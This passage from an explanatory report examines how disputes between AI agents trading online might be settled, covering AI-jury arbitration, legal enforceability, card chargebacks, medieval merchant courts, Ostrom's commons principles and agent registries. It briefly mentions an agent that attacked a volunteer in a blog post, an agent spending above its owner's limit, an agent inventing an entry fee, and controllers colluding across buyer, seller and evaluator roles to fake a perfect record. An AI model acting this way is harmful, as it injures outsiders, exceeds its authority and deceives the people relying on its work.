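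She would pay a $5 fee to file a dispute over $50, refundable if she wins. A panel of AI arbitrators is drawn at random from a list that Stone's company, SwarmSync, maintains, and the losing side pays them 2% of the price, or $1. That may cover the computing, but not phone calls to swimming pools. Human arbitrators handle disputes above $1,000. Either side can appeal once, for one and a half times the original fee.

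Stone illustrates the procedure with a hotel booking. A small business asks its agent for a room in Portland without naming the state, and the agent spends $250 on a room in Maine instead of Oregon. The panel blames the vague order and returns $175 to the business. The business loses half of the $25 filing fee, so it recovers a net $162.50.

This result is odd because the hotel supplied the room the agent had booked, and the buyer and its agent made the mistake. If hotels had to refund most of the price in such cases, they would have good reason to turn agents away. A fairer panel would probably leave the loss with the buyer, or with the company that supplied its agent.

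The ADRP draft is inconsistent about what happens if the first panel of arbitrators misses its deadline. One passage recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing new arbitrators, while a table lists a refund to the buyer as the default. The draft covers only American businesses for now, and Stone requires a 90-day trial before general use. He credits much of the design to a brainstorming session among AI agents.

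### When a ruling has legal force

A ruling that controls escrowed money isn't necessarily legally binding. A smart contract will pay whomever its jury names, even if no court would have reached or recognised that ruling. Conversely, the winner of a valid, court-approved award may collect nothing if nobody can find the loser's money.

In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act makes most written agreements to arbitrate enforceable. The winner can ask a court to confirm the award, which then has the force of a judgment, so officials can seize the loser's property or bank funds. Under the New York Convention, more than 170 countries recognise one another's awards, with limited exceptions. An AI jury's ruling would have to meet several conditions to benefit from these laws.

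**Consent.** Both parties must have agreed to this way of settling disputes. Nearly every American state has a law that lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal. But somebody must have authorised the software, and courts usually enforce online terms only against a customer who had reasonable notice of them. The law is unsettled on whether a file that only an agent has read gives the agent's principal enough notice. An arbitration agreement signed by the writer herself would be much safer than relying on LCP's lowest level.

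The losing side also needs **notice** of the case and a chance to answer. If a seller's agent received the complaint while the owner was on holiday, the seller could argue that it never had that chance. Kotecha's rulings against absent parties would be especially easy to attack on this ground.

**Identifiable parties.** A court can sometimes reach an anonymous defendant. In 2022, a New York court let lawyers notify an unknown hacker by sending the hacker's wallet a digital token with a link to the court papers. But the claimant still has to identify who owes the debt before seizing a house or bank account. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, an April 2026 summary of its work on this, lists questions that any framework has to answer, including who is behind an agent's action and on whose behalf it acted. Those two questions are still unanswered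 for the anonymous swimming-pool seller.

A **fair hearing** can take place entirely on paper if the parties agree. But an American court can cancel an award if the arbitrators were corrupt or clearly biased, or refused to hear important evidence. A jury that accepts one block of text from each side is vulnerable to the objection that it refused such evidence. Ast's slides leave open whether arbitrators may be anonymous or have a financial interest in the dispute. Some countries are stricter about who can judge. French law, for example, requires a human arbitrator in domestic cases.

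Kleros has avoided some of these difficulties. In a dispute between a landlord and a tenant in Mexico, the contract named a human arbitrator who had to put the question to Kleros's jurors. He wrote their answer into an ordinary award, and a Mexican court enforced it in 2021. This gave the court a named arbitrator, identifiable parties and a familiar kind of document. The case is a useful model for other services, though it does not show that a court would enforce a jury's vote without an arbitrator's award.

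A ruling that doesn't qualify as an arbitration award may still bind the parties by contract. If the writer and the seller had promised to accept an expert's decision, refusing to follow it could be a breach. The winner would then have to file an ordinary lawsuit, which is slower than asking a court to confirm an award.

### When the loss is larger than the escrow

Suppose the writer publishes the table in a guidebook and has to pay $8,000 to reprint it. An escrow jury can refund her at most $50. To recover the rest, she has to bring a claim against the seller, prove that the bad data caused the loss, and find assets worth seizing. The seller's terms may also limit its liability to the price of the job.

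Before accepting the $50, she should check the terms she agreed to. If they make the jury's ruling final for every claim about the job, she may not be able to go to court later. If they cover only the escrow, she can still sue for the reprint.

When a solvent company runs an agent, a court can order the company to pay. The Unchained summary is too pessimistic about such cases when it suggests that escrowed money may be the only leverage over agents, since nobody can jail them. It is about right for the swimming-pool seller, whom the writer couldn't trace. A larger deposit from the seller would help there, but few sellers would lock up $8,000 to earn $50.

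Likewise, if the jury wrongly releases her payment, a court cannot erase the transfer from the blockchain, but it can order an identifiable seller to pay the money back.

### Mistaken purchases by card

With card payments, unlike escrow, the seller gets the money first and the buyer can have it taken back. The cardholder complains to her bank, which claims the payment from the seller's bank. The seller can accept the claim or send evidence against it. If the banks still disagree, the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, decides between them. The buyer doesn't need to know who operates the seller's agent, because the seller's bank already has a customer it can charge.

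When the seller is at fault, that makes a card much safer than an x402 payment, which has no chargebacks. Suppose the writer's agent orders the waterproof camera from earlier, and it never arrives or the shop sends a different model. The writer can dispute the charge on the usual grounds even though software placed the order, and the shop normally bears the loss. The card networks generally allow about 120 days to file a dispute. Federal law separately gives credit-card holders at least 60 days after the bill to report goods that were not delivered as agreed.

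Poor quality is harder to dispute. Federal law lets a credit-card holder withhold payment over it only if the purchase cost more than $50 and took place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. The $50 table doesn't meet the first condition, so she would have to rely on the card network's own rules for goods that don't match their description.

If the writer asks for a waterproof camera but her agent misreads a listing and buys the wrong model, the shop has done nothing wrong by sending what it described. She will usually bear the loss unless the shop accepts returns or the company behind her agent agrees to pay. The bank has no obvious ground for a chargeback, and if she authorised the agent to shop, she could not truthfully tell the bank that she never made the purchase.

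American law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, which protects her if a thief steals the card details. But a purchase doesn't count as unauthorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. The rule was also written for people, so a court would have to decide how to apply it to software. The debit-card rule is harsher on a consumer who gives another person her card details, because that person's payments generally count as authorised until she tells the bank otherwise.

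Regulators haven't clarified who settles a dispute between agents or whether the ruling is binding. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reported in August that an industry body governed the standard agents use to spend money, and that the US government had issued no rules.

A purchase above the writer's limit falls between an honest mistake and a theft. Suppose her agent pays $260 when she allowed only $200. If she told only her agent about the limit, the shop can argue that the agent appeared to have authority to pay. She has a much better case for a refund if the shop received a signed mandate stating the limit before it charged her.

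## What do these tools lack that institutions have?

An institution is a lasting set of rules with recognised ways to apply, enforce and change them. *Institutions* (North, 1991) uses the word more broadly for all the constraints people devise to structure their dealings, both formal, such as laws and property rights, and informal, such as customs and taboos. Either kind lowers the cost of trade only if somebody enforces it, and enforcement takes resources.

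North argues that people cooperate easily when they trade repeatedly, know each other's past conduct and are few in number. Agents on an open network lack these conditions, as did the long-distance traders he describes. At first those traders sent relatives with the cargo. Later they relied on standard weights, notaries, consuls and merchant courts, and on foreign princes who protected their settlements in return for revenue. A signed hash of a delivered file does part of a notary's job, but most of the rest have no obvious counterpart among the agent tools.

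### Judges without police

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, model how merchant judges could have kept traders honest without a state behind them. In the model, traders meet a new partner each round, never meet the same one twice and can't see how others have behaved. Left to themselves, they all cheat. Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge, the "law merchant", who keeps records and hears complaints but cannot seize anything. Each round goes like this:

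1. Before trading, each trader pays the judge a small fee to ask whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. If both have asked and both records are clean, they trade honestly. Otherwise they refuse to deal.
3. A trader whose partner cheats can complain, at some cost, but only if she paid to ask in step 1.
4. The judge awards damages if the complaint is valid.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay.
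6. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judge records the unpaid judgment, and later partners refuse to trade.

Each step gives someone a selfish reason to do what the whole market needs. Traders ask about their partners because they would otherwise lose the right to complain. Victims complain because they expect to collect. Cheats pay the judgments against them because they could not keep trading otherwise.

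The damages have to fall within a certain range. Suppose a seller earns $10 from an honest job and $40 from cheating, the fee for asking is $1, and the seller values a dollar earned next round at $0.90 today. Its future honest trade is worth $81 (9 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1). Damages below $30 wouldn't cancel the gain from cheating, and a seller who owed more than $81 would rather walk away than pay. The damages also have to exceed what it costs the victim to complain. An award of $40 would work if complaining cost $15. If it cost $300, as formal arbitration easily can, no award would be both large enough to be worth claiming and small enough for the seller to pay.

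In general, if honest trade earns 1 per round, the system works when

(1 − Q) × δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C).

Q is the fee for asking, δ is the discount factor, α is what a cheat earns, J is the award and C is the cost of complaining. f(J) is what it costs a cheat to pay J, which can be more than J if, for instance, the cheat has to sell land at a loss to raise the money.

Traders in the model can't change their names. If a seller could return under a new name for $5 and buyers treated it like any other newcomer, it would ignore every judgment above $5, so the threat in step 6 would have almost no effect.

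The judge's record is much simpler than a set of ratings because it shows only whether a trader has an unpaid judgment, which the trader can clear by paying. Milgrom and colleagues also consider a corrupt judge who threatens to invent a judgment unless an honest trader pays a bribe. The trader may do better to refuse, because paying once invites further demands, and the judge loses a fee if the trader refuses. They do not solve the case they consider hardest, in which a cheat bribes the judge to hide a real judgment.

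The model was inspired by the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. The fairs' authorities controlled entry and jailed merchants caught cheating, so the boycott mattered mainly for merchants who had already left. Kadens goes further in questioning this story in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, which argues that medieval merchants had little need for a specialised law of their own. Ogilvie and Carus (2014), whose survey covers the fairs, also conclude that economic history does not support the view that private arrangements successfully replaced public authority.

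Milgrom and colleagues show mathematically that records and rulings can support each other without state force if the conditions hold, and this result doesn't depend on the history. But anyone who cites the medieval merchants as proof that agents can manage without courts is relying on a case that historians dispute. Milgrom and colleagues also explain that states later took over because traders don't have to ask about every partner when an official can seize a cheat's property.

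### Farmers who fine each other

Ostrom (1990) studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations, in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines. Their rules differed, but she found eight features that helped to explain why they lasted:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is related to what they contribute.
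- Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
- Disputes have a quick, cheap and local forum.
- Outside governments accept the users' right to organise.
- Larger systems divide these jobs among several layers.

Ostrom found that a good reputation was not enough, and that neighbours who had known one another all their lives still spent time and money on monitoring and fines. But monitoring often took little effort. In Spain, the farmer next in line for water waited at the channel, so the farmer before him could hardly run over time. In Alicante, a board outside the tavern listed who had received water and how much. In a federation of nine irrigation groups in the Philippines, members owed an average of 39 days' unpaid work in 1980 and missed only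 about two. In five of the groups, absent members paid their fines in full.

She called these principles speculative and did not claim that an institution must have all of them. She also chose to study communities that had lasted. Their members expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, while the operator of the swimming-pool seller may disappear within days.

### Seven questions

These works suggest seven questions to ask about a tool. The question about outsiders goes a little beyond the works, because agents can harm people who never joined any market. For example, an agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer, in a blog post. Long-lived institutions do not always do well on this question. In Alicante, farmers needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the irrigation assembly, but 63% of the farms were smaller than one hectare.

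| | Open registry (ERC-8004) | Escrow contract (ERC-8183) | AI jury (Internet Court) | Payment network (Visa) | Arbitration body (AAA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Nobody, beyond what the code blocks | The parties to one job | The parties to one agreement | Banks, and shops through their banks | Parties who agreed to arbitrate |
| Who makes and changes the rules? | The standard's designers; the contract's owner | The standard's designers; each platform | The project's developers | The company | The AAA, within the law |
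| Who monitors? | Volunteers and scoring services | The evaluator | Nobody until a party complains | The network and the banks | Nobody until a party complains |
| What sanctions hurt? | A bad score, until the agent is replaced | Losing the payment | Losing the deposit | Chargebacks, fines and exclusion | An award that courts can enforce |
| Who hears appeals? | Nobody | Nobody | A larger AI panel, where available | The network | A court, on narrow grounds |
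| Do affected outsiders have a voice? | They can comment on drafts | No | No | Only through regulators and courts | Rarely |
| Does outside law recognise the result? | As evidence at most | Perhaps as a contract | Perhaps as a contract | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers are debatable. Losing the payment penalizes a seller who has spent a day compiling a table, but it hardly affects one who submits an empty file and hopes the evaluator won't look, because that seller has done no work. A deposit would give that seller something to lose, but the basic escrow contract doesn't require one.

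The AI jury's appeal is also only a partial substitute for an institution's. It offers more than the escrow contract does, but the larger panel that hears the appeal may repeat the first panel's mistake.

Payment networks give shops and cardholders little direct say in their rules, but legislators can intervene. Since 2015, European Union law has capped the fee that a shop's bank pays the customer's bank at 0.2% for consumer debit cards and 0.3% for consumer credit cards. Legislation is a slow and indirect way for users to influence a network, but an open registry has no company for legislators to regulate.

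Whether the law recognises an escrow payment depends mostly on what the parties agreed outside the contract. Reid and colleagues recommend that the terms for valuable deals name the arbitrators, the standard of evidence and a cancellation period. They add that this process works only at human speed, and the agents may have made a hundred more deals in the meantime.

The payment network and the arbitration body come closest to being institutions by this test, and both existed long before AI agents. The newer tools do best on narrow tasks, such as keeping a record that outsiders can't alter or holding $50 until a named party decides. Xu (2026) is more optimistic, writing in *The Agent Economy* that a smart contract can serve as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court all at once. Xu's example is a computing job with a cryptographic proof of completion, which leaves little for a court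 to decide, but a smart contract can't be used to judge the writer's complaint that the pools have closed.

Others have applied different tests with broadly similar results. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that an open network of agents with no shared rules or way to settle disputes is not a society, however often the agents interact. *Governance by Design* lists sixteen institutions that an internet-wide society of agents would need. It scores enforcement two out of four because the mechanisms exist but are not coordinated with other institutions or based on shared norms.

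*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) scored the specifications of five agent protocols on six features, with up to two points for each: membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, referral to a human, and an audit trail. ERC-8004 scored 2 out of 12, and MCP and A2A scored 1 each. None of the five had voting, a record of dissent, or referral to a human.

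Those scores are less damning than they look, because Kang and Diponegoro tested whether a group of agents could use a protocol to make a joint decision, such as whether a company's software meets its compliance rules. Two strangers trading a dataset don't need to vote. They do need sanctions, but the test leaves reputation and payments out of its definition of governance. Its most useful result may be that Kang and Diponegoro found no governance extensions for A2A more than six months after it became public, although anyone can publish one.

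### Who can change the registry?

Somebody may be able to replace the rules that a smart contract follows. *ERC-8004 Upgradeable Implementation*, a guide for developers, describes registries built in two parts. One part has a permanent address and holds the records. The other contains the program, which anyone holding the owner's key can replace. A new program could change who may leave ratings, or alter the ratings already stored.

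Without upgrades, nobody could repair a faulty registry that 100,000 agents already use. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100, for example, would require a change to the program. The guide advises owners to require several keys for an upgrade, impose a waiting period or hand control to a governance body. A waiting period would give users notice of a change, but they could stop it only if they also had a vote or a veto. The addresses in the guide are for test networks, so they don't show who controls the live registries. Anyone can look up the address that owns a live contract, but they may not be able to find out who holds its keys.

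The uncertainty has practical effects. In June 2026, an outside developer wanted to add the missing Validation Registry on Base, but found that the published sample code didn't work with the live Identity Registry because it called a function the registry lacked. In the discussion thread for the standard proposed by De Rossi and colleagues, he asked its designers and "whoever deployed" the Base registry whether they had plans of their own. He said he would go ahead in about a week unless somebody objected, and he did so in early July.

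He expected the deployment to cost about four cents. He stressed that his version was not official and offered to defer to one that was. Another developer connected an agent to it almost immediately. It is encouraging that he filled a gap politely, but his deployment also shows that anyone can spend a few cents to set up something that looks like part of the system.

*ERC-8004 in production* objects to having one registry for each blockchain, because a single owner then controls the identity of every agent on it, and a stolen key would affect them all. It reports deploying separate registries for three collections of digital tokens, each with its own owner. Ethereum's *Minimal Agent Registry*, a draft standard, would similarly let anyone set up a registry. In the discussion, another participant also disliked the upgradeable contracts but thought ERC-8004 was already too well known to displace.

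Separate registries limit the damage one owner can do, but they weaken exclusion. Buyers have to find the right registry and combine records from several, and a seller with a bad reputation in one can open an account in another. Fairs smaller than those in Champagne had a similar problem. According to Milgrom and colleagues, a merchant could visit a small fair just long enough to cheat somebody, then return to Champagne with his rights there intact.

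### Votes, freezes and blacklists

When jurors or validators gain influence by staking tokens, a wealthy party can buy influence over rulings. If a system draws three jurors at random, in proportion to their stakes, a party that secretly controls 30% of the stakes will have a majority on about 22% of juries. An appeal to everyone who has staked tokens would reduce that party's power, provided most of the others vote.

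In March 2025, UMA's token holders ruled on a disputed Polymarket bet over whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States. They ruled that it had, although it hadn't. Turnout was part of the problem, and news reports attributed about a quarter of the votes to one large holder using three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling contradicted its users' expectations but refused refunds. An AI jury whose members stake tokens could fail in the same way, even with excellent models, because operators choose which models to run.

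Payment companies have more direct power. Visa decides which agents to list in its Trusted Agent Protocol directory. Most x402 payments use USDC, and its issuer, Circle, can freeze the coins at any address. In August 2022, Circle froze USDC at addresses linked to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, after the US government sanctioned the service. A seller using an open protocol and a public blockchain can therefore still lose access to its money because of one company's decision. A court-ordered freeze could help a cheated buyer, but nobody is likely to ask for one over $50.

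Tools that run on Base also depend on Coinbase, which runs the sequencer (the system that puts Base's transactions in order), created x402 and operates the Bazaar directory. Coinbase can't forge a user's signature, but it has much more influence over agent commerce on Base than the word "decentralised" suggests.

### What standards bodies can require

The bodies that write agent standards have very little power to enforce them. The IETF publishes specifications that companies may ignore, and it has no inspectors. Ethereum's editors check a proposal's format but don't judge whether anyone should adopt it, and nobody has to follow even a finished ERC. The x402 Foundation can decide what its specification contains but can't make a seller give a refund.

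Standards become binding when somebody with power requires them. For example, a council founded by the card networks writes the rules for protecting payment card data, and the networks make banks impose those rules on shops by contract. A shop that ignores them can face charges from its bank or lose the right to take card payments. A large marketplace could likewise require signed agent cards or evidence of purchase, without waiting for a government to act.

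The main official work in the United States is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. In February, the centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

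NIST's cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper that month on agents' identity and authorisation. It proposes a project to show how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents in their own systems. Applying them would help a company find out which of its agents had opened a customer file, but it wouldn't help the writer find out who had sold her the table. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, although regulators and customers sometimes insist on it.

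Singapore's media and technology regulator published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit in advance what their agents can do and to make named people accountable for the agents. The framework is official but voluntary. The Australian government published Reid and colleagues' study with a disclaimer that the study doesn't commit the government to any course of action.

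Under the European Union's revised regulation on electronic identity, from 2024, a court can't reject an electronic ledger as evidence merely because it is electronic. If the ledger is "qualified", which requires one or more supervised providers to run it, the law also presumes that its entries are intact and in the right order. ERC-8004's registries probably don't qualify, because no supervised provider runs Ethereum. Even if they did, the presumption would cover only whether the ratings are intact and in order, not whether they are accurate.

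No government has yet set out how to handle agents' reputations or disputes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists mechanisms for reputation, mediation and contracts between agents as subjects for research, which implies that the current tools are unfinished.

### When a seller loses a dispute

The law merchant's system worked because rulings changed a trader's record, and merchants used that record to decide whom to trade with. The agent tools mostly lack these links. Neither ERC-8004 nor ERC-8183 requires anyone to record a lost dispute against the seller, so if an AI jury refunds the writer, the next buyer may never learn that the seller lost.

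Some developers have built a partial link. Assay Protocol's developer wrote in the thread on ERC-8004, the standard by De Rossi and colleagues, that the protocol's escrow contract posts a rating there after every successful settlement. The rating runs from 0 to 1,000 and is based on the seller's settlements. The developer didn't say whether the contract also posts one after a lost dispute. If it doesn't, a seller that earned a high score, lost its next five disputes and then stopped completing jobs would keep its last good score on the public record. Posting the result of every job, good or bad, would fix this at little cost.

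A ban in one place rarely applies in another. Moltbook, the Bazaar and OpenAI's directory share no list of banned agents. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would link an agent's entries on different blockchains and give it a single identity that the owner can't transfer, which would prevent owners from selling an agent's good reputation. But TAP's published design reduces each agent's address to one of ten million numbers. With about 3,700 agents, there would be an even chance that two shared a number, so the system would need a way to tell them apart.

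Card payments are an example of a strong link. Mastercard runs a list called MATCH of merchants whose banks have dropped them for reasons such as fraud or excessive chargebacks. Other banks check it before accepting a new merchant, and entries normally stay for five years. The list names the owners as well as the business, so starting a new company may not help. A dishonest seller would find a listing much harder to escape than a bad rating.

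The same list shows the danger of linking systems before there is a good way to correct mistakes. One bank's error can shut a business out of card payments almost everywhere. To get the entry corrected, the merchant generally has to persuade the bank that made it, which has little reason to hurry.

ERC-8004 offers even less to an honest seller with a false rating. If the reviewer won't revoke it, the seller can only post a response. Nobody decides which side is right, though RNWY describes this as a form of dispute resolution. In the law merchant's system, a trader could clear the record by paying. American credit bureaus must generally investigate a consumer's complaint within 30 days and remove information they can't verify. A scoring service for agents could adopt both rules without changing the blockchain. It would ignore ratings that a neutral third party had rejected and lift a penalty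 once the seller had paid.

### Could the tools grow into an institution?

Visa began as a small, badly flawed tool and grew into an institution that nobody had designed as a whole in advance. In 1958, Bank of America mailed about 60,000 unrequested credit cards to people in Fresno, California, and the programme soon suffered heavy losses from fraud and unpaid bills. As other banks joined, they argued over settling payments. In 1970 the banks took joint control of the system, and over time they developed shared rules for fraud, disputes and membership.

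Agent tools could develop similarly. A marketplace might start by recording each escrow result, then require deposits, and later pay an outside panel to hear appeals. The marketplace's members could agree to honour one another's bans. Each step would be useful by itself, and experience with small payments would reveal mistakes before much money was at risk. Kang and Diponegoro already see signs of this. They write that ERC-8004 added reputation about six months after researchers pointed out the gap, and they expect the governance gap to narrow considerably within 6 to 12 months.

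Reputation was easier to add than penalties because a single developer can write a ratings contract. For a penalty to work across ten marketplaces, ten companies have to agree to it, and some of them profit from the sellers they would have to exclude.

North gives a reason to doubt that growth is automatic. He describes bazaars in North Africa and the Middle East that have operated for centuries without price lists, consumer guides or fully standard weights. Traders there profit by knowing more than the other side, so the most successful have little reason to share what they know. A seller who profits when ratings are confusing, or a company that sells private scores, may have just as little interest in a reliable public record.

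The tools could also give false assurance because they rely on each other. ERC-8183 relies largely on reputation to keep evaluators honest. That reputation may come from ERC-8004, where the best evidence for a rating would be a completed job, but a job counts as completed when an evaluator approves it. Somebody who controls a buyer, a seller and an evaluator could therefore produce a perfect record in all three places for little more than the fees. The law merchant's records and rulings also depended on each other, but the traders had lasting names and the judge was not secretly one of them.

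Gatta and colleagues point out that the controller of an anonymous agent can abandon it and lose little. More tools won't change this unless at least one of them has consequences for someone who can't simply leave.

Companies that already check identities and move money are best placed to require verified operators and enforce rulings. If Visa, Coinbase or a large marketplace did so, buyers would be safer quite quickly. Those companies would then also decide who may trade, and could favour their own agents or charge more for admission. Visa's member banks gave up ownership when it became a public company in 2008, and in 2024 the US Justice Department sued it for allegedly monopolising debit payments. An appeal outside the company and a right to take one's record elsewhere would reduce the danger, but companies in this position have little reason to offer either unless customers demand it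 or the law requires it.

Human institutions may also be the wrong model for some of these tools. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) argues that familiar institutions are solutions to human limits, and that other arrangements may be possible for agents because people can copy them. A court can't rerun a builder's decision to use cheap bricks, but if an operator had preserved an agent's exact configuration and inputs, an investigator could run a copy a hundred times and see how often it invented an entry fee. That would be better evidence than most human disputes offer, though somebody would still need the authority to make the operator hand over the files.
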